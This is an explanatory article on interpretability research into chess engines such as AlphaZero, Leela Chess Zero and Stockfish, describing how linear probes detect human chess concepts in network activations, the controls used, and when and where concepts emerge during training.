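# Finding human and non-human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, Leela and other superhuman engines

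## AlphaZero, Leela and the reason for looking inside them

Chess engines are programs that choose chess moves. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, and engines have since become so much stronger that the developers of Stockfish, the engine with the most tournament titles, describe version 18 as stronger than any human even on old hardware. For a long time, people could look in an engine's source code to see why it rated one position above another, because programmers had written the rules for evaluating positions by hand. AlphaZero, which Google's laboratory DeepMind presented in 2017, has no such rules. It evaluates positions with a neural network, a very large formula whose millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, get their values from training.

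Interpretability research tries to work out what such networks compute. Chess suits it well because people have studied the game for centuries and named many of its ideas, such as the pin or the passed pawn (a pawn with no enemy pawn left to stop it). A researcher can pick one of these ideas, look for something inside the network that corresponds to it, and check the match on as many positions as needed. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, did this for AlphaZero's network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021).

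### AlphaZero's network

The network receives a chess position as a stack of 119 grids, each 8×8 like the board. Twelve of the grids mark where the pieces stand, one for each type of piece on each side. The grid for the mover's own knights, for example, has a 1 on every square with such a knight and a 0 elsewhere. Two more record whether the position has occurred before. The network receives these fourteen grids for the current position and each of the seven before it, which makes 112. The last seven cover the side to move, the four castling rights and two move counters. The grids always show the board from the perspective of the player whose turn it is. The input is based only on the rules of chess and doesn't indicate that a queen is worth more than a pawn.

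The position then passes through 20 layers. A layer is one stage of calculation, and the numbers that come out of it for a given position are its activations. In AlphaZero each layer produces 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, so 16,384 activations in all. From the second layer on, each one copies the activations of the layer before, adds a correction computed from them, and sets anything negative to zero:

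new activations = max(0, old activations + correction)

Because of the copying, information that an early layer has worked out can survive into the late ones.

The corrections are computed by convolutions, each of which calculates a square's new numbers from only that square and its immediate neighbours. Every layer after the first applies two convolutions in a row, so information can travel one square in the first layer and two more in each later layer. A bishop in one corner cannot affect the numbers for the opposite corner, seven squares away, until the fourth layer. Some ideas therefore cannot appear in the earliest layers, however the network is trained.

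After the twentieth layer, the network splits into two outputs. The policy assigns a probability to every possible next move. The value is the expected result of the game for the player to move, expressed as a number between −1 and 1.

Most of the research on these networks treats the activations of a layer as a point in space and looks for meaningful directions in it. A made-up layer with three activations instead of 16,384 is enough to show the idea. Suppose that in positions A and B the player to move still has both bishops, and in C and D does not:

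| Position | Both bishops | 1st activation | 2nd activation | 3rd activation | 1st minus 3rd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | yes | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| C | no | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| D | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

No single activation separates the two groups. The first is 3 and 1 with the bishops and 2 and 0 without them, so any cut-off misclassifies at least one position, and the other two columns are no better. Subtracting the third activation from the first separates the groups perfectly. This subtraction is a direction, meaning a list of weights with one per activation, here (1, 0, −1). A direction can represent a chess idea even when no single activation in the layer does. A linear probe finds the weights from many example positions.

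### Search and self-play

AlphaZero chooses its moves by running Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores lines of play and uses the network to evaluate them. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree of lines already examined. At each step, the search picks the move with the highest sum of two quantities: the average value found so far beyond that move, and a bonus that is large for moves with a high policy probability and few visits. When the search reaches a position that is new to the tree, it runs the network once and includes the resulting value in the average of every move along the path. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move. The search then chooses the move with the most visits, which may not be the one with the highest policy probability.

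The same search supplies the training data. The weights start out random, and the system plays games against itself. Each training step draws 4,096 of the last million positions and adjusts the weights to bring the policy closer to the search's move probabilities and the value closer to the actual result of the game. McGrath and colleagues ran a million of these steps, slightly more than the original AlphaZero. Every thousand steps, they saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, and began using the updated network to play new games. The network improves because it plays a little better with search than without it, so the search results are worth imitating.

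Self-play could easily settle into repeating the same few games. To prevent this, the system chose the first thirty half-moves of each game at random, favouring the moves its search had visited most, and mixed noise into the policy. It used no human games at any stage.

### Leela's open version

DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's network, so outside researchers mostly study Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0), an open-source recreation of it. Like AlphaZero, Leela originally combined a convolutional network with policy and value outputs, MCTS, and training on self-play. Its developers have since replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, the design that also underlies large language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of words in a language model and the 64 squares of the board in Leela. A mechanism called attention lets every square draw on every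 other square within one layer, so information about a bishop in one corner can reach the opposite corner without passing through several layers.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe the current design, a transformer, and compare it with its convolutional predecessor. The transformer has 15 layers and 191 million weights, and the convolutional network has 195 million weights. Each transformer layer has 1,024 activations for each square, or 65,536 in total. When each network played as part of the full engine, the transformer won 846 of 2,000 games, drew 931 and lost 223, a lead of 112 Elo points. (On the Elo scale, a lead of 75 points means an expected score of about 0.6 per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.) Monroe and colleagues also argue that the design helps interpretability, since a researcher can trace an activation or an attention pattern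 to a particular square.

Leela's transformers are less of a blank slate than AlphaZero was. Monroe and colleagues trained their network on stored games instead of starting from random play. The games came from a self-play run of April 2024, in which an earlier transformer examined about 600 positions per move, and the new network learned to predict that engine's move choices and the games' results. The games were still played by a machine, but one that was already trained.

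The networks also differ in their input. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) study Leela transformers that receive, with every square, a list of the squares that at least one type of piece could reach from it in one move. AlphaZero's network had to learn from its games that a bishop's diagonal matters, whereas Leela's developers put the diagonals into the input of these networks, so finding them in the activations would not be surprising.

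### How Stockfish differs

Stockfish, which comes from the older tradition, searches far more positions than AlphaZero and does far less computation on each. The AlphaZero preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), reports 80 thousand positions a second for AlphaZero and 70 million for Stockfish. Until some years after version 8, which won a major engine championship in 2016, Stockfish scored each position with a formula that people had written. The formula adds separate terms for material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns, space and so on, and a programmer can print the value of each. McGrath and colleagues used those terms as ready-made definitions of human chess ideas.

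Later versions added a small network, of a type known as NNUE, that can run at these speeds. The Stockfish developers removed the hand-written formula in version 16.1. They report training version 18 on over 100 billion positions of Leela's evaluation data, and for Stockfish 19, released in 2026, they had a strong Leela network rescore all the training positions. The old Stockfish is therefore the better source for anyone who wants human ideas in the form of code, because the current one has learned much of its judgement from a self-taught network.

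Stockfish is also, by most measures, the strongest engine there is. It beat the newcomer Reckless by 59 to 41 in the final of the January to April 2026 season of the Top Chess Engine Championship, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela did not reach that final, and had lost the previous one to Stockfish with 21 wins, 43 draws and 36 losses. The gap is small, though, and depends on the conditions. Leela has won a cup and two other events in the same series ahead of Stockfish. A hobbyist's *Diary STC rating list*, based on very fast games, had Leela first in January 2026. In Fischer Random, a variant with shuffled starting positions, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 and Leela at 4080, a difference well within the margin of error.

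### The network without the search

These results all come from complete engines. Interpretability researchers examine the network alone, which is weaker and processes a position once to output a policy and a value. Monroe and colleagues measured how well Leela's networks play on their own, using two ways of choosing a move. One was to play the move with the highest policy probability. The other was to run the network on the position after each legal move and play the move that led to the best value.

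| Network | Way of choosing the move | Elo | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | policy | 2374 | 93.5% |
| Transformer | value | 2466 | 97.2% |
| Convolutional | policy | 2096 | 82.1% |
| Convolutional | value | 2168 | 92.5% |

The 2374 rating and the 4080 above come from different pools of opponents, so the 1,700-point gap between them doesn't measure how much search adds. Neither number converts directly into a human rating. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that another searchless network, the one Monroe and colleagues used to fix their scale, is rated 2299 in an engine tournament and 2895 in online blitz against people. Nobody has tested such networks against people at classical time controls. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, call Leela's network grandmaster-level.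 Miłosz and colleagues prefer "master", which seems safer given how little evidence there is from games against people.

Lin and colleagues analyse a position that shows what search adds. White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn with the queen, but Leela's policy gives that move 28.8% and gives 35.8% to a pawn capture that does not end the game. Playing from the policy alone, Leela would miss a mate in one. With search it would almost certainly find the mate, because a move with a probability of 28.8% soon gets a visit, and one visit is enough to discover that the game is over. Miłosz and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Leela's network alone solved 93.9% of a set of 100,000 puzzles, and in 71% of its failures it ranked the right move second, so search often has only to correct the order.

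McGrath and colleagues deliberately left out the search because they wanted to capture the "intuitive" side of chess. This is the judgement that comes before calculation, and it is in the network.

### The question in 2021

By 2021 researchers had found human-like features in several neural networks. An image classifier had single neurons that responded to mountain tops or to snow, and language models carried information about syntax. McGrath and colleagues saw two reasons why other networks might not have such features. First, these networks had learned from human-made data, and people had also chosen the classifiers' categories, so the human concepts could have come from the training. Second, none of the networks was better than people at its task, and a stronger system might work in ways that have no counterpart in human thought.

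AlphaZero offered a way to test both doubts at once. It had never seen a human game, and with its search it was superhuman at chess, Go and shogi. If its network nevertheless contained something like king safety, imitation could not be the explanation. McGrath and colleagues therefore concluded that if human concepts appear in AlphaZero, they are likely to appear elsewhere, though it is harder to say how far that extends to general-purpose models. A negative result would have mattered just as much. If the network's representations had nothing in common with human ideas, any explanation of its moves in human terms would be an after-the-fact rationalization, and they thought further investigation would probably not be fruitful.

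The test addresses the first doubt more cleanly than the second. AlphaZero is superhuman when it uses search, as McGrath and colleagues specify, but they probed the network without it. If Leela's results are any guide, that network alone plays at about the level of a strong human. It learned from the choices of a superhuman system, so it may well contain knowledge that people lack. But finding human concepts in the network does not show that the superhuman part of AlphaZero's play depends on them.

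On the first doubt, the absence of human games rules out copying, but agreement could still come from chess itself. A player who loses a queen for nothing usually loses the game, and any learner that predicts results well has to pick that up somehow. McGrath and colleagues looked for knowledge of this kind, which every good player would arrive at, by comparing separate training runs and the history of human play. Agreement on material is therefore the least one should expect. King safety and mobility are a harder test because people describe them less precisely and weigh them against other things.

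## Defining a chess concept and fitting a probe

To look for a concept such as king safety in a network, a researcher first has to define it precisely enough for a computer to measure it in any position. McGrath and colleagues treat a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. Their simplest example returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other functions return whole numbers, such as the difference between the two sides' pawn counts, or values on a continuous scale, such as Stockfish 8's total score. The researcher writes these functions without reference to the network, then tests how well the network's activations predict their values.

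### Writing the functions

McGrath and colleagues took some of their functions from Stockfish 8's hand-written formula and wrote another 116 themselves. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, studied a later version of the Stockfish formula and explain what its terms measure. Some examples of both kinds:

| Concept | Origin | What the function measures |
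| --- | --- | --- |
| Mobility | Stockfish | How many safe squares the pieces can move to |
| Space | Stockfish | How many central squares are secure |
| King safety | Stockfish | Weak squares and pawn cover near the king, and enemy pieces that could attack it |
| Threats | Stockfish | Attacks on weak points in the enemy position |
| Check | custom | Whether the player to move is in check |
| Queen capture | custom | Whether the player to move can take the enemy queen |
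| Mate threat | custom | Whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move |
| Pinned pawn | custom | Whether the player to move has a pawn pinned to the king |

The custom concepts in the table follow from the rules of chess, so nobody can dispute their values. The Stockfish terms involve a good deal of judgement. A programmer had to decide how much to deduct for a missing pawn in front of the king, for example. The engine also computes separate middlegame and endgame values for each term, then blends them according to how much material is left.

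Stockfish's developers made a neural network the main evaluation in version 12, in 2020, so version 8 was already out of date when McGrath and colleagues used it. They chose it so they could relate their findings to earlier observations. Later researchers have kept using it for a similar reason. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* uses the same terms so that its measurements stay comparable with those for AlphaZero.

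Researchers can also define a concept by examples. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used positions that experts had labelled with ideas such as "knight outpost", a secure forward square for a knight. This avoids having to write a formula for an idea that players recognise more easily than they can define. But experts label positions slowly. The collection that Lomasov and colleagues used has 1,500 positions, while a function can quickly label a hundred thousand.

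### Choosing the positions

McGrath and colleagues picked 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games, and computed the concepts and activations for every position. They then removed duplicate positions, because the same openings recur across many games and a probe could get a test position right just by having memorized it in training. From the remaining positions, they drew 100,000 for training, 30,000 for validation (choosing the probe's settings) and 30,000 for the final test.

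For yes/no concepts, they balanced the data so that half the positions contained the concept. Otherwise, a probe for a concept found in 3% of positions could reach 97% accuracy by always outputting "no". Balancing leaves less data for rare concepts, but even the smallest training set had 50,363 positions.

Using human games is a compromise. Lovering, Forde and colleagues, who probed AlphaZero-style agents for the board game Hex in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), point out that AlphaZero did not learn from human chess games. Its network might represent a concept better in positions from self-play than in positions from human games, or the reverse. Pálsson and Björnsson, who probed Stockfish's network, instead took 100,000 positions from games generated by Leela.

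### Fitting the probe

For one layer of AlphaZero's network, the probe multiplies each of the 16,384 activations by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

prediction = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄a₁₆₃₈₄ + b

For a yes/no concept, the probe then passes this sum through the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A result above 0.5 counts as a yes. In both cases, fitting the probe means finding the weights that make the following total as small as possible:

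average of (prediction − concept value)² + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₆₃₈₄|)

Fitting a probe does not change the network. McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate set of probe weights for each combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they examined.

The second half of the total is called an L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. The probe has 16,384 weights, so some activations will match the concept in the training positions by coincidence, and without a penalty the probe would use them. The penalty rises at the same rate as a weight moves away from zero, however small the weight is, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless changing it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. This produces a sparse probe, which uses only some of the activations.

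In the three-activation example from the previous section, the weights (1, 0, −1) give 1 for positions with both bishops and −1 for the others. The logistic function turns these into 0.73 and 0.27, so every prediction is off by 0.27 and the average squared error is 0.07. Tripling the weights improves the predictions to 0.95 and 0.05 and cuts the squared error to 0.002, but the sum of the weights' absolute values rises from 2 to 6. With λ at 0.01, the large weights have the lower total, 0.06 compared with 0.09. With λ at 0.1, the small weights do, with 0.27 compared with 0.60. McGrath and colleagues chose the λ that worked best on positions they had kept out of the fitting.

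Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the procedure on Leela networks with AlphaZero's architecture. They tried 0.01 and 0.001 for λ and reported the better score for each probe. They covered eight concepts, including material advantage, doubled pawns and threats to either queen, and found a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero results. They judged this by comparing plots, since the two sets of checkpoints don't line up exactly, but it still means the findings don't depend on a network nobody outside DeepMind can inspect.

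### Scoring the probe

For concepts with a range of values, McGrath and colleagues report r², also called the coefficient of determination. It compares the probe's errors with those of a much lazier method, which is to predict the average value for every position:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

The five positions below are invented. The concept is the difference in material, measured in pawns, and its average is 0.

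| Position | Concept value | Prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Sum | | | 3 | 20 |

Here r² is 1 − 3/20, or 0.85. Perfect predictions would score 1, predicting 0 every time would score 0, and anything worse would score below 0. Squaring makes large errors count heavily. If the prediction for position 5 were −1 instead of 2, the squared errors would add up to 18 and r² would fall to 0.10, even though the other four predictions stayed the same.

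For yes/no concepts, the score is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that guessing gets 0:

score = 2 × accuracy − 1

For a yes/no concept, a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8. This is not equivalent to an r² of 0.8 for a continuous concept, so it makes little sense to rank the two kinds of concept against each other by score.

### What the controls are for

AlphaZero computes its activations entirely from its input, so a high score can't mean that the network has added information about the concept. Anyone who could work out the concept from the activations could also work it out from the input by running the network first. For example, the placement of the pieces already determines whether there is a threat of checkmate. This follows from the data processing inequality, by which computation can lose information about something but never create it.

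Computation can make information easier to use. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu and colleagues (2020) give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. In classical information theory, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans, but nobody can use it until the messages are decrypted. Xu and colleagues define a measure of information that depends on what the reader can compute, and by this measure decryption creates information. If the reader can only compute weighted sums, the measure is proportional to the r² of the best such sum. McGrath and colleagues interpret their scores this way, so a rising score from one layer to the next means that the network has moved the concept into a form that can be read with a weighted sum.

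A probe's score means little without a comparison. In principle, a weighted sum can count pieces directly from the input grids, for instance by giving the same weight to every square of the grid for the mover's knights, so a high score for the difference in knights doesn't require any learning. No simple sum over squares can find a mate threat, because it depends on how the pieces work together. McGrath and colleagues separate such cases by fitting the same probe to the raw input. They also fit it to a network with random weights, because scrambling the input into thousands of new numbers can make some concepts easier to read by accident. Many of their concepts score low on both and much higher in the trained network, and only that difference can be due to training.

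Pálsson and Björnsson used the raw-input comparison on Stockfish's network. One of the hand-written terms, "winnable", lowers the evaluation in endgames known to be hard to win. The probe's score for "winnable" was more than four times higher after the network's first layer than on the input, while its score for space hardly rose. "Winnable" also matters far more than space to that network's evaluations. This fits the idea that a network makes the concepts it relies on more accessible, though two concepts are weak evidence.

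McGrath and colleagues added a third control, a "concept" with random values, and its score was zero everywhere. This is evidence against errors such as test positions leaking into the training data, because even a powerful probe can't predict random labels for positions it has never seen. For the same reason, the control can't reveal whether a probe computes too much of a real concept itself.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a stricter control for probes of language models. Each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels and apply them to new sentences, but the language model can't have represented them, so any success comes from the probe's own learning. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Linear probes were more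 selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is a good reason to keep a probe simple. A large network trained on AlphaZero's activations might learn to find mate threats from the piece positions alone, and its success would not show that AlphaZero represents mate threats.

### Why a low score is hard to interpret

A probe this simple can miss a concept that the network represents, either because a weighted sum of activations can't read it or because the weights needed make the L1 penalty too large. The penalty favours concepts concentrated in a few activations. Suppose one layer contains a single activation equal to the number of knights, and another contains 64 activations, one for each square, that add up to the same number. A weighted sum can read both perfectly, but it needs one weight of size 1 for the first layer and 64 for the second. With λ at 0.01, the penalty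 is 0.01 for the first and 0.64 for the second. For a balanced yes/no concept, a probe that uses no activations and always outputs 0.5 has an average squared error of only 0.25. Ignoring a concept that is spread across the board can therefore give a lower total loss than reading it.

Pawn concepts probably have this problem. Doubled pawns, two pawns of one side on the same file, can occur on any of the eight files, so the evidence for them is likely to be in different places in different positions. If a probe for doubled pawns scored badly, the network might make little use of the concept, or this probe might just be unsuited to detecting it. Hammersborg and Strümke found that Leela's networks represent pawn concepts more strongly in the earlier layers, so the result also depends on which layer is probed.

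One remedy is to make the probe use the same weight on every square. In AlphaZero this would mean summing each of the 256 kinds of activation over the board, which leaves 256 weights instead of 16,384. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested such probes on an image classifier and found that they generally matched the intended concepts better. In chess they would suit a question like "are there doubled pawns anywhere?" better than one about a particular square.

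The activations that a sparse probe selects do not show where in a layer the concept is located. If several activations carry nearly the same information, an L1 penalty keeps some and drops others more or less arbitrarily. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) discusses this weakness for language models. A probe refitted on other positions could select different activations and score equally well.

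A low score can also mean the function is wrong. Stockfish 8's king safety function is one group of programmers' attempt to put a difficult idea into numbers, and a network that represents king safety better would not match it. Pálsson and Björnsson could examine this because Stockfish 14.1 contained both the hand-written formula and the neural network that replaced it. Switching to the network had immediately made the engine 80 Elo points stronger. When they tried to predict the network's evaluation from the hand-written terms, they got an r² below 0.5. King safety contributed 0.019 to that r², compared with 0.086 when they predicted the old formula's total.

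Pálsson and Björnsson then looked at positions where the formula and the network clearly favored opposite sides. The formula often exaggerated the danger from a queen or rook that could attack the king at once, while the network's evaluation better reflected whether the attack would lead to anything. They conclude that the network has found a different and better way to evaluate king safety. A researcher who saw only the poor match with the formula might have concluded that the network had no way to evaluate it. AlphaZero's agreement with Stockfish's threats term falls late in training, and this likewise may not mean that AlphaZero has stopped evaluating threats.

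### What else can produce a high score

A probe can score highly without detecting the concept itself, because it is fitted to anything in the activations that helps predict the concept, including things that usually occur with it. In human games, for example, a player facing a mate threat is often losing already. A probe that had found only a direction for "the player to move is losing" would therefore predict mate threats much better than chance, even on a balanced test set.

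Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how well a probe can do using such correlations. For a concept like "horse", they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. Then they trained a second probe, using as positive examples 50 images that the first had classified as horses but that contained none. Across horses and 147 other kinds of object, these second probes recognized the real objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The two probes for a concept also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical. Probes for sinks and toilets, which are different objects found in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. So a good part of what an ordinary horse probe detects is probably the horse's surroundings, such as grass and hay.

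The AlphaZero probes had at least 500 times as many training examples and a penalty on their weights, so they were less likely to fit coincidences. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, showed mathematically that a probe without any penalty relies too much on directions in which the activations hardly vary and which match the target only by accident. In their experiments on a toy transformer and the language model Llama-2-7B, a moderate penalty helped and a very strong one did harm. Unlike the AlphaZero probes, theirs were penalized on squared weights, but the finding probably applies to both. However, more data and a sensible penalty don't remove a real correlation, such as the one between facing mate and having a losing position.

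Testing such a probe on positions where the correlation no longer holds can expose it. Lomasov and colleagues trained probes on a transformer that plays without search, using expert-labelled positions from standard chess. They then tested the probes on 240 Fischer Random positions, where the shuffled starting setup makes familiar opening patterns rare. Accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%, and across six concepts the sparse probes lost between 4 and 11 percentage points. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks the concepts themselves.

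That conclusion is too strong. If the probes had merely learned the wrong patterns from standard chess, training them on Fischer Random positions should have fixed the problem, but accuracy for knight outposts was practically the same, at 72.5%. Forty positions per concept may have been too few to learn from. The network also plays Fischer Random much worse than standard chess, so its activations may contain less information about the concepts. The experiment does show that a probe's accuracy on one kind of position may not hold for another.

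Another check keeps the positions but shuffles their labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict from a language model's activations whether it will succeed at a question. Success was more common at some points in the model's text than at others, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only the point. To rule this out, the researchers trained a second set of probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same point. All 50 real probes scored higher than their shuffled counterparts. A chess version could shuffle the king safety values among positions with the same material. If a probe trained on the shuffled values scored as well as one trained on the real values, the original probe would have been measuring material rather than king safety.

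There is no probe score above which a concept counts as present. An r² of 0.6 may come from a network that has a slightly different version of the programmer's concept, or from one that has only something related to it. Comparisons between layers or checkpoints are safer, because the concept function and the positions stay the same and only the network's activations change. Even a perfect score would only show a correlation, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. The network might compute something that a probe can read but never use it to choose a move, and only intervening on the activations can show whether it does.

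High probe scores also don't guarantee a good explanation of a move. The 2025 system Concept-Guided Chess Commentary ranks 21 concept probes on Leela's network and gives the top five to a language model to write a comment. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested whether such comments describe something general enough to apply to other positions. The system scored 0.051, compared with 0.031 for a baseline and 0.296 for a method that searches for its own combinations of features. For a knight move in a 1980 game by Anatoly Karpov, the system commented that the knight was centralised, while the other method's explanation combined material, king safety and attacking pressure.

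### Learning from a probe's errors

A probe's errors can be more informative than its score. McGrath and colleagues examined the probe for Stockfish 8's total score at the tenth layer of the fully trained network, where it was most accurate. They took the 0.05% of test positions with the largest squared errors, about 15 out of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe predicted a score more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange.

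Suppose Black has just taken White's queen and White is about to recapture. Stockfish's formula scores the pieces on the board at that moment, so Black appears to be a queen ahead. This does no harm in play, because Stockfish's search continues through exchanges before it applies the formula. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so a simulation can end halfway through an exchange, and the network's evaluation of that position will be badly wrong unless it accounts for the recapture. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network has therefore learned a minimal form of looking ahead.

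On this account, the probe's worst errors are positions in which the network's assessment was better than the label. They also show that the probe is tracking a correlate of the score on the board, namely the score after all exchanges. The two scores are nearly the same in quiet positions, so a probe trained mostly on such positions can match Stockfish well by tracking the correlate. They differ much only when a queen is about to be captured.

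This pattern is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if Black's queen were open to capture in one position out of five, it would be open to capture in all twelve by chance only about once in 240 million tries. But the largest errors were likely to involve the queen anyway, because it is the most valuable piece that can be captured. These positions therefore don't show whether the network handles smaller exchanges equally well.

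The explanation for this pattern is less certain than the pattern itself. Pálsson and Björnsson found that Stockfish's own network also recognises forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote without any search. That network has no policy output and works inside an engine that searches through exchanges, so foresight in the network isn't needed to make up for a search that stops too early. Learning to predict who will win may be enough to produce this foresight, whatever search the engine uses.

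## Tracing when and where concepts appear in training

McGrath and colleagues fitted their probes at every layer of AlphaZero's network and at many training checkpoints to see where and when each concept becomes readable. They also tracked how the network's evaluations and preferred moves changed during training. They could then ask whether there is a natural order for learning chess or whether different learners take different routes.

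### Reading a what-when-where plot

For each concept they drew a what-when-where plot, a grid of probe scores by training step and by layer. A small invented one looks like this:

| Layer | Step 0 | Step 16,000 | Step 64,000 | Step 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (input) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

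Each row shows when in training a layer acquires the concept, and each column shows at which layer of a checkpoint the concept becomes readable.

The top row and the left column contain two of the controls, the raw input and the network with random weights. Both stay near 0.1, so the rise to 0.76 must come from training. McGrath and colleagues used a fixed set of human games. If they had used AlphaZero's own games, the positions would have changed as its play improved, which could have caused some of the change in the scores.

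### When concepts become readable

Probes for Stockfish 8's total score do very badly during the first 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps their r² exceeds 0.75 after ten layers, and it levels off at around 128,000 steps. Probes for many other concepts start to improve near 32,000 steps, 3% of the way through training.

Probes for Stockfish's threats term become more accurate at first, then less accurate late in training, while AlphaZero is still getting stronger. Other concepts stay hard to probe throughout training. Most of these are about pawns, such as the number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as the player's only bishop.

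The point in training at which a concept appears can also depend on how it is probed, as with material. One custom concept adds up a side's pieces on the beginner's scale, with 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. In their preprint, McGrath and colleagues report that probes can read either side's total at every layer and checkpoint, and even from the input, but can read the difference between the two totals only after training.

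The penalty on the probe's weights probably explains this. To add up one side's material from the input, a probe needs a weight for each type of piece on each square, and the sizes of these weights sum to about 1,330. The difference needs both sides' weights, which sum to about 2,660. At the lowest penalty strength tested, 0.003, the penalty is about 8. If one side is typically two pawns ahead, a probe that always predicts no difference has an average squared error of about 4, which is less than that penalty. The plot therefore shows when a compact version of the difference appeared in the network's activations. AlphaZero could have been making some use of the separate piece counts long before that.

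### Where in the network they appear

In the trained network, scores for most concepts rise quickly through the early layers and are flat from about the tenth layer. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later layers either choose moves or compute things outside the list of concepts tested.

The network's design explains some of the early rise in probe scores. Information needs four layers to cross the board, so a probe in the first few layers can detect a queen capture by a nearby piece but not by a distant one. This limit can't explain increases much deeper in the network. Scores for mate threats by the opponent rise throughout the network, which suggests that it takes some account of the opponent's possible next moves.

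Three Stockfish terms show the opposite pattern. In well-trained networks, probes recover threats, the middlegame material score and imbalance best at an early layer and much less well after it. (Imbalance compares combinations of pieces, with a bonus for having both bishops, for example.) Since each layer starts from a copy of the one before, later corrections must have overwritten this information or changed it into a form that a weighted sum can't recover. McGrath and colleagues suggest that these terms are intermediate results that the network uses to compute something else. A researcher who probed only the last layer would have missed them.

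In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering and colleagues looked for a regularity in these depths by studying Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. The concepts are standard patterns, such as two pieces that their owner can always join because the opponent can block only one of two gaps. Probes detected a pattern best in the final layers when completing it would win at once, and in the middle layers when it was still far from deciding the game. Lovering and colleagues suggest that urgent patterns require information from more of the board, or that they feed directly into the choice of move.

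They see the same tendency in AlphaZero's chess plots, where check is clearest in late layers and imbalance in early ones. However, they sorted the chess concepts informally after seeing the plots, and not every result fits. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained a network on a 6×6 board. Check was again clearest near the output, but a threat to the opponent's queen, which is almost as urgent, was clearest in the early layers.

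Transformers show a similar division between early and late layers. Lomasov and colleagues probed an 18-layer transformer and found human concepts easier to read in its early layers than in its deeper ones, which they describe as drifting away from human ideas. But threats also become harder to read in AlphaZero's deeper layers, and there the information may only have changed form. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* measures how the moves favoured at each layer of a Leela transformer would change Stockfish's evaluation terms. These preferences hold steady from layer 6 to layer 10. From layer 11 on, they shift smoothly up or down, and the network's playing strength rises sharply. That fits the idea that late layers mostly choose moves.

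### Which concepts predict the evaluation

A concept can be readable in the middle of the network without having much to do with its outputs. McGrath and colleagues therefore added a second method, which ignores the activations and predicts the value output from the concepts themselves:

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the concept values in a position, and the w's are weights fitted separately for each checkpoint. Tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, the range of AlphaZero's value. Suppose the concepts are differences in piece counts, with a weight of 0.2 for pawns and 1.8 for queens. The predicted value is then 0.20 for an extra pawn and 0.95 for an extra queen. A queen is worth 9 pawns, the ratio of the two weights.

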